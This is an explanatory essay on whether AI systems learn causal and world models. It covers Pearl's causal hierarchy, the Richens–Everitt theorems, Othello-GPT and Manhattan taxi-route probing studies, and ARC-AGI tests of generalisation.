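The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- **Seeing.** The trees are swaying. How likely is it that there is wind?
- **Doing.** If I shake the trees, how likely is it that there will be wind?
- **Imagining.** The trees swayed yesterday while the wind blew. Would they have swayed if it hadn't?

In the wind example, the answer to the first question is 90% regardless of the direction of causation, but the answer to the second depends on it. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises this by showing that even complete knowledge of the answers at one level is almost always insufficient to answer every question at the next. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist, but picking a world's probabilities at random would produce one with probability zero.

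Experiments therefore have limits too. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who take a dummy pill. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone ill who would otherwise have recovered. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Repeating the trial won't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug, which is a question about imagining.

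The theorem applies to a learner that makes no assumptions about how causes work. Someone who already knows that branches can't cause wind doesn't need to experiment with the trees. Richens and Everitt note that observations alone can be enough to identify the direction of a cause if the process that produced them satisfies additional assumptions. So a good inductive bias can sometimes replace an experiment, but its assumptions must be true, and the learner must get them from somewhere.

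### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that, in a broad class of tasks, a system can't cope with new situations unless it knows what causes what. This result makes the causal hierarchy theorem more important.

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. An agent observes part of this environment, makes one decision and receives a score for the result. The agent's regret, δ, is the difference between its average score and the best possible average score. Richens and Everitt then change the environment with interventions, such as fixing one variable at a certain value or adding noise to it. They tell the agent what has changed but don't let it practise. They prove that if the agent's regret is low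 under every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. When δ is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and when δ is zero, the reconstruction is exact.

A bet on the wind shows roughly how the proof works. An agent can buy a 95-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the wind is blowing. Someone is shaking the trees, and the agent knows the probability *q* that someone is also running the giant fan, which always makes wind. If *p* is the agent's probability of wind from the shaking alone, the ticket is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* dollars. An agent that thinks wind moves trees has *p* = 0.5 and starts buying when *q* passes 90%. One that thinks trees make wind has *p* = 0.9 and starts buying at 50%. An observer can therefore find the agent's beliefs about cause and effect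 by varying *q* and noting when the agent starts to buy. Richens and Everitt's proof does this systematically, using mixtures of many interventions.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at high risk, and can't retrain by making random decisions and observing who dies. To judge well, the doctor or a medical AI would need to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

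The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims the same result "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that work through their effects on the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. More importantly, the 2024 proof requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. The proof also shows only that the agent contains the information in the model, not that it stores this information in any particular place.

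Both sides can use this result. If the training data don't determine which of two variables causes the other, no algorithm can make a system robust to every change that depends on that direction. But if a system is robust, the data must have been sufficient, perhaps with help from the system's inductive biases. Experiments on trained systems can therefore test whether text is enough.

### Learning from other people's experiments

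LLMs don't have to intervene in the world themselves, because people have written down the results of many interventions. A model that reads about an experiment can learn the same fact as the person who performed it. Clinical trials, recipes, repair manuals and complaints about failed repairs all describe what happened when somebody changed something. Videos also show people pushing, dropping and cutting things.

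This is a strong reply for anything people have already tested and described, but it doesn't help with experiments nobody has done or skills people can't put into words. Records of ordinary actions can also mislead, because people usually act for a reason. Suppose a doctor sees 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and gives a drug to 90 of the severe cases but 10 of the mild ones. The drug raises the survival rate from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

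- With the drug, 54 severe and 9 mild cases survive, or 63 out of 100.
- Without it, 5 severe and 72 mild cases survive, or 77 out of 100.

If the records leave out how ill each patient was, the drug appears to kill people, although it helps both groups. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the drug by chance. The doctor's records also describe interventions, but more records of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

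### Games and simulators

Another reader of Constantin's first essay asked why an AI couldn't learn about causes from video games. In a game, the learner can act, see what follows and easily start again, millions of times if necessary. It might also get into the habit of testing its guesses by changing one thing at a time, which would be useful outside games too.

However, a simulator can only teach the causes and effects that its makers built into it. If the programmers didn't know that a certain alloy cracks in the cold, the learner can't discover it from the simulator. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator because the rules of chess fully determine what each move does. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge that systems of this type mastered many games but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

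Rich Sutton has since become more sceptical of artificial data. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they consider synthetic data, which a program generates, "a big mistake". According to their "big world hypothesis", no agent or simulator can capture more than a small part of reality, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Even if they are right, a simulator may be good enough for some purposes. Pilots who have practised engine failures in a flight simulator are better prepared for real ones, although the simulator leaves out almost everything about the world.

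### How much text is left

Until recently, companies could improve their models by collecting more text, and by 2024 Meta was using about 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3. Silver and Sutton argue that most of the data sources that can improve a strong model have run out or soon will. They don't say how much is left, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and that companies would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

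The central estimate is that there was about 20 times as much text as Meta used. A company that keeps the best balance between text and parameters would need about 240 times as much computation to use all of it, if the original Chinchilla constants are used. That increase is a little more than one GPT generation by Ord's count, and companies have already made part of it. The limit is not sharp, because companies can also train on the same text more than once or buy private text.

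A shortage of text is different from a shortage of observations, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model still lacks. Another 300 trillion tokens of similar text might add few facts to the first 300 trillion, while a few pages describing a well-chosen experiment could teach a model more than a large amount of repetitive text.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems produce their own data by acting and observing the results. They think this data will eventually far exceed the human data in use. The data would also improve as the system improved, because a stronger agent tries more informative things, whereas any fixed method of generating data soon falls behind the system.

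Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a system that checks proofs.

They want future agents to differ from LLMs in four ways. An agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, not from separate conversations. It would act through sensors, software and laboratory equipment as well as text. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning they would come from the consequences of its actions. For example, it would be rewarded for a cake recipe because someone ate the cake and enjoyed it, not because an expert read the recipe and approved it. If people reward only what they expect to work, the agent can't discover anything they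 underrate. Finally, it would plan with a world model that it corrects whenever a prediction fails.

Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They argue that people got beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them on the world, and that an agent that can't do this would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

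This view is persuasive about the long run but too strong for individual discoveries. Maxwell based his equations largely on other people's published experiments, so a better learner could sometimes find new knowledge in old records. Physicists still had to build a transmitter to confirm his prediction of electromagnetic waves.

AlphaProof is also weaker evidence than it looks. A proof checker is as exact as the rules of chess, so computing power alone can produce unlimited experience of mathematics, but no such checker exists for cakes or cancer drugs. Silver and Sutton reply that the world has many measurable signals, such as costs, exam results, heart rates and crop yields. They suggest that a network could combine these into a reward suited to each user's goal, and correct the reward when the user is dissatisfied. They call this a sketch of one approach.

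Their view doesn't fall entirely on one side of the dispute. They think today's technology is already a sufficient foundation, "with appropriately chosen algorithms". But they also call for new methods of exploring, building world models and learning from long streams of experience. The last of these is close to the continual learning that Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build.

Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round ever. In September it added six "cofounders", three of whom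 had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The publication Transformer describes the plan as learning from experience and play without imitating human data, and expects no product for quite some time.

Investment in the company shows only that investors find the idea plausible. The company also needs a lot of hardware. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has chosen Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. So computing power still matters to those who believe that experience is the missing ingredient, especially if much of that experience comes from simulation.

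### What experiments cost

If new knowledge depends on experiments, it may arrive slowly however intelligent the experimenter is. Before ChatGPT existed, one forum essayist argued that superhuman AI would be of limited use for this reason. The essayist pointed out that the world already has billions of general intelligences, its people, many of whom can be hired for less than two dollars an hour. People in the Bronze Age were intelligent enough to make steel, but they lacked furnaces hot enough to smelt it, mines, trade routes and ways to test the mixture of iron and carbon, and each of these required earlier tools. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum physics, couldn't have discovered anything about quanta if he had been born in the Stone Age.

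The essayist applied the same argument to training. It is fairly easy to train a program to detect cancer in images, because doctors can find out later which patients had it. Training a program to cure cancer is much harder, because if a patient dies after one treatment, nobody can go back and try another on the same person.

A critic replied that improving intelligence is worthwhile even if other things also limit progress. Aeroplanes made crossing the Atlantic much faster even though they didn't shorten boarding. An AI could also be quicker, cheaper or better organised than a team of people, and current research is far from the limits set by the speed of factories or DNA synthesis.

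The critic's point is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 999 months, or about 83 years. A better plan is to mix half of the compounds together and test the mixture, then continue with whichever half contains the active one. This takes ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so ten months. A cleverer plan still is to number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing the compounds that have a 1 in that place. The laboratory can test all ten at once, and the pattern of results spells out the number of the active compound after a single month. (This assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another.)

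Good reasoning has shortened the search from 83 years to a month without any new facts about the bacterium. It can't shorten it further, because the test takes a month, and without more knowledge no plan can identify the compound with fewer than ten yes-or-no results. Silver and Sutton accept a similar limit. They note that a new drug will need real-world trials even if AI designs it, and suggest that this may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

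The limit varies greatly between subjects. A program can test a new sorting algorithm in a fraction of a second, while a trial that measures whether patients survive five years takes five years. A good causal model could shorten later trials by predicting survival from blood tests in the first month, but researchers would first have to follow enough patients for five years to check those predictions.

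## The view that capable systems already contain world models

Some researchers think that capable systems already contain models of the world, even when nobody designed one. Part of their case is a proof by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent able to reach many distant goals in an environment must have learned how that environment responds to its actions. If so, Brooks was wrong to think that an intelligent machine could do without a model. The rest of their case comes from experiments in which researchers look for such models inside trained networks.

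### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Mathematicians call this a fully observed Markov process. A list of all its probabilities is a complete model of the environment, because anyone who has the list can simulate any course of action.

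A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either in the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, such as going to the kitchen, starting the dishwasher and returning to the charging point. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough. The proof limits the agent's regret by assuming that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

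For example, a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability *P*. An observer who wants to know *P* gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press a red button, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most *k* times;
- press a blue button, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot has to choose a button before it touches the door. If *P* is 0.7, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times and a 38% chance of opening more than seven times. A perfect robot therefore presses blue for every *k* up to 6, and red from 7 onwards. The observer raises *k* one step at a time, sees the switch at 7, and estimates *P* as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. The observer can recover the whole model from the robot's choices alone by doing the same for every state, action and result.

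An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.4, it could still press blue at *k* = 7, because its 38% chance there is more than 0.6 times the 62% chance it would have with the alternative. The estimate would then be 0.75. But it couldn't press blue at *k* = 8, where its chance would be 15% instead of 85%.

### How accurate the recovered model is

According to the theorem, the error in each recovered probability is at most

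√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

- *n* = 51: √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105
- *n* = 501: √(0.5/450) ≈ 0.033

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. At a depth of 501, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one reveals *P* to within 0.1. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0066, two-thirds of *P*.

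Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception, because they don't need a world model. Such an agent might want a lamp on in the next step and have two buttons that can each turn it on. It presses the button with the better chance, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%, so its choice shows only which is higher. A second theorem confirms that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on what any single probability could be.

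Richens, Everitt and their colleagues tried the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with goals of depth 600. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract an existing model, but not that a model appears in an agent built without one.

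Real agents rarely see everything, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act at random, δ has to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, since the error in the example with a depth of 501 can reach 0.046 instead of 0.033.

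Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. The two alternatives for the door together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, whereas Cifuentes has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a perfect robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on one failure, but on one failure rather than four openings in a row, then *P*³ > 1 − *P* > *P*⁴. These two choices alone put *P* between 0.68 and 0.72.

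The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, such as whether a door is open. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. The only skill it needs is judging in advance which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result does not hold in general if the goals refer to what the agent can observe, and that it might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

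### What the theorem leaves open

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a similar theorem, arguing that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. But they defined "model" so loosely that a regulator could count as one while taking the same action in every state, like a heater that is always on. The newer theorem is much stronger because it recovers probabilities that someone could use to make predictions.

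Still, the theorem covers only one given environment. An agent that could reach every goal on a chessboard would contain a model of chess but might contain nothing about the weather. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent would learn a model of something new, or how much experience and computation that would take. If wind and trees change in the same step, an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without any information about whether wind moves trees or trees make wind. The direction of causation matters when the environment itself changes, and Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem about causal models covers that case.

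The theorem is also hard to apply to anything as large as the real world. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and an observer can recover them one by one. A room described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so nobody could check every goal or recover every probability. An agent that performed well in such a room would need a compressed model that covers many states at once.

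*General agents contain world models* concludes that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This supports the sceptics as much as the optimists, because if the data or the learning algorithm can't provide that model, no method of training the agent directly will produce a general agent. The theorem also can't show that an existing LLM has a model of the physical world, because nobody has shown that an LLM can reach a wide range of distant goals there. Showing that an LLM has such a model requires evidence from the network itself.

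### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know the position and current colour of every disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only symbols such as C5 and D6, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all games that started with a particular one of the four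 possible opening moves, a quarter of the total.

The researchers then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate network trained to extract information from the main network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and in the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of squares. A powerful probe might calculate the board on its own from traces of the moves, so the researchers also applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network, where it was wrong about roughly 26% of squares.

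A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour, then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is good evidence that the network works out its moves from something like a board.

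Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board more simply than it had seemed. Li and colleagues had also tried probes that only take weighted sums of the network's internal activity, and these got more than 20% of squares wrong. When Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of probe to distinguish "mine" (the discs of the player whose turn it is) from "yours" (the opponent's), accuracy rose to 99.6%.

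Arithmetic explains the difference. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum can calculate that product, so a simple probe cannot read the colours from a network that stores "mine" and "yours". With this code, adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's colour. This meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement of a simple mapping from activity to the state of the world.

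But the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal. Checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours might then be enough. Editing the board still changed the network's moves in the endgame, so it seems to use both the board and some local rules.

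Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did a similar experiment with a map of Manhattan and reached a more sceptical conclusion. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi journeys into lists, each giving the origin, the destination and then the direction of every turn, such as north or south-west. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if traffic had changed the length of the streets, and a third on random walks.

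All three did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

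A stricter test used pairs of taxi routes that reach the same corner, such as one that goes north and then east and another that goes east and then north. If both taxis have the same destination, they have the same legal routes from that corner, so a system with a correct map should accept the same continuations in both cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

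Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether a few mistakes could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

Finally, they forced detours on the networks by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was far more robust. Its share of valid routes was still 93% with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, and 51% with a 75% chance.

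### A good map and a poor sense of place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map inside the same random-walk network than its routes suggested. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the network's internal record of the taxi's position, moving it to a different corner next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new corner in 93% of 200 test cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and random edits worked only 8% of the time.

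The network also represented the streets. When the researchers activated the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection became more active for 77% of streets. This is closer to a full world model than a record of disc positions in Othello is, because it includes the result of each action.

Beckmann and colleagues think the network produces such bad routes despite having a good map because it sometimes loses track of its position. It has to represent thousands of intersections with 1,600 numbers per layer, so their patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the true position is much stronger than the rest, but on a long journey that is still far from its destination, it weakens and a wrong one can become the strongest. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations, with at least 60 moves made and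 20 still to go, made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct position should repair the network's behaviour. When the researchers did this after every move, the share of test journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. Under forced detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. Losing its place therefore explains most of the network's failures on ordinary journeys, but it has other weaknesses on detours.

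This overturns Vafa and colleagues' conclusion for the random-walk network, but not for the others, as the table shows.

| Training routes | Amount of training text | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | Intersections identifiable inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million tokens | 6% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion tokens | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion tokens | 100% | 99.6% |

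The detour figures come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues' probe gave the right intersection in more than 90% of cases for all three networks, but it used a different method and counted positions along typical routes rather than separate intersections. Beckmann and colleagues found a working "compass" that pointed towards the destination in the two networks trained on shortest routes. A compass and rough information about which turns are legal may be enough for a network trained only on efficient journeys.

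### What made the difference

The taxi networks allow an unusually direct comparison of data, algorithms and computing power. The second and third networks have the same design, size (1.5 billion parameters) and training method, but only the third has a good map. It was trained on nearly three times as much text as the second, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the second was trained on 14 times as much text as the first and did no better than it.

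Random walks include turns that no sensible driver would make, so they record where those turns lead. This makes them similar to experiments. Shortest routes are more like the records of a doctor who always prescribes the drug that seems best, which don't show how the other drugs would have worked. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. That comparison is less clean because the random games outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one.

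Beckmann and colleagues also tried other networks on the random walks. A much narrower one handled detours better than the large one, succeeding 78% of the time instead of 63%. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn improved its representation of streets from 82% to 95%, but hardly improved its routes. They conclude that the data mattered most.

The shortest-path network's failure was partly due to its learning algorithm, though. Each shortest route reveals real streets, and a perfect learner could probably have pieced together most of the map from 2.9 million of them. Better data made up for the algorithm's weakness.

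### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without learning a law that would be useful elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted the planets' later positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that matched the network's answers, they got a meaningless expression instead of Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different expressions.

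If a planet moving in a circle is at 10°, 20° and 30° on three evenly spaced dates, anyone can predict 40° for the next, at the same distance from the star, without knowing about gravity. But the rule behind that prediction can't be used to calculate other things, such as how the force would change for an equally heavy planet twice as far away. Newton's law can be used to calculate both the orbit and the change in force, which would be a quarter as strong.

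Vafa, Chang and colleagues concluded that such networks rely on rules specific to their training task. They also found that networks tend to treat two states as similar if both allow the same next moves, which they took as another sign of shallow learning. Beckmann and colleagues dispute that inference, because their random-walk network also groups intersections this way but can still tell them apart. The grouping even helps, since a network that mistakes one corner for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn. So grouping states by their legal moves doesn't show that a map is missing. This objection doesn't affect the result about forces, where the network gave wrong answers.

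A broader reply to both the taxi and the orbit studies is that their networks are small and each learned from a single kind of data. A network trained only on the positions of planets gains little from representing force as a separate quantity. An LLM is also trained on text about falling apples, tides, rockets and Newton's law itself, and one model of gravity would help it predict all of that text. The reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to encouraging results from small networks, such as Othello-GPT's success in finding the board, which would also be weak evidence about LLMs.

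### Evidence from larger models

Vafa and colleagues tested eight LLMs on puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3" both leave the same single arrangement possible, so any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of statements left the same possibilities open, it often accepted a continuation after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring 0.21 out of 1. None of the eight LLMs scored above 0.6 on this test or on a related one.

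These models are now old, and Beckmann and colleagues found a weakness in the score when they studied the taxi network. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network correctly identified that both routes ended at the same intersection. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test, because the continuations were long and difficult and the network later lost track of the position. Something similar could have happened in the puzzles. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form a representation from information in their prompt and then fail to use it. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence against an internal model than it first appears.

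In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggest that as networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures, because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall.

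Huh and colleagues compared two networks by giving both the same items, such as pictures and their captions, and listing each item's nearest neighbours in each network. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf, cat and fox in one network and wolf, cat and sheep in the other, the overlap is two out of three. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they acknowledged that this could mean either weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

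The score also depends on how many items the researchers compare. If 1,000 pictures fall into 100 kinds, with ten of each, two networks that agree only on the kinds will give every picture the same nine nearest neighbours and get a perfect score. With a million pictures and 10,000 of each kind, the same two networks would share only about one neighbour in 1,000. So a high score on a small collection may show only that both networks can distinguish kinds of things, such as dogs and bridges.

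Yuan and Søgaard's seven models formed similar representations of the Othello board, a small example of convergence. But they learned from the same kind of data, and the convergence hypothesis is most interesting when the data differ. Even if networks represented exactly the same things as similar, this wouldn't show that they share a world model, because similarities between things don't capture how those things change or how actions affect them.

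### One model or many local rules

Sceptics propose instead that a network contains many local rules, each of which works in a narrow range of situations. People use such rules too. A commuter may drive to work for years by turning left at the church and right at the petrol station, and be lost when roadworks close the street. *General agents contain world models* notes that people often generalise by quick rules of thumb or by similarity to earlier cases. Using local rules therefore doesn't rule out having a world model as well. The evidence from Othello's endgame suggests that one network can have both.

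The two possibilities imply different results when a single fact changes. Manhattan's 4,580 intersections allow about 21 million combinations of origin and destination, and closing one street may affect many of them. A system that stores the street once needs only one change, while a system with separate rules for different journeys needs a change to each affected rule.

Researchers could test this by training a network on a few dozen journeys that all go to one neighbourhood and avoid a newly closed street. They would then ask it for journeys to other neighbourhoods that used to run along that street, in both directions. To check that the network hasn't just learned to avoid one turn, they could also ask questions that involve no turns, such as which places now take longer to reach. If nearly all of the affected answers change correctly and the rest stay the same, the network probably has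 one map. If only journeys like the practised ones change, it has local rules. Partial success would show how far the map extends.

A network that failed might still have updated its map but represented its current position too weakly. Researchers could test this by strengthening its internal representation of that position, as Beckmann and colleagues did. If that corrected many different kinds of answer at once, the network already contained the map before the intervention.

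The theorem about general agents suggests another test that needs no access to the network. An observer can estimate the chance that the sticky door opens from the agent's bets on ten pushes, then estimate it again from bets on several openings in a row. If the agent uses a single model, the two estimates should be about the same. If the first is 70% and the second 40%, the agent is using different rules for two questions about the same door.

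## How systems cope with tasks they have never seen

A network that contains only local rules should fail at a task unlike anything in its training, while a system that can model the world in general should work the task out after a little experience. Most tests can't be used to distinguish the two, because a high score may come from extensive training on similar questions. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to remove that advantage. The best scores on the second and third versions have since risen from almost zero to more than 95%, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects general ability.

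### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because programmers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaZero, for example, became superb at chess by playing 44 million games. Chollet's formal definition measures knowledge in bits, using the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task gets credit for

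generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience. Chollet then averages the result over a range of tasks.

The lookup table of falling balls would get no credit for a fall of 4 seconds, because it gives the wrong answer. The formula gives the right answer after a single timed drop, but it would get little credit, because someone had already given it the law. A learner that discovered the law from a few drops would get much more credit than either.

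Nobody can calculate this quantity for an LLM, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and nobody knows which parts of the training text are relevant. Chollet instead designed his tests to keep priors and experience small for every solver. The tests require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another, and they provide only a few examples.

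### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

One such rule is to remove everything except the largest shape. The first pair might show a red shape of nine cells, a blue one of four and a green one of two, then the same grid with only the red shape left. This pair would also fit the rule "keep whatever is red". The second pair rules out that reading because the largest shape is yellow and only the yellow one is left. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle of this generation.

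ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules combine several steps or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to discover. A puzzle might have a key in one corner that shows a one-holed shape beside a red square and a two-holed one beside a blue square. The solver must recognise that this is a key, count the holes in the larger shapes elsewhere and colour each one accordingly. People need about five minutes on average. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet co-founded and that runs the tests, reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people.

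### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to try the controls and see what changes. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

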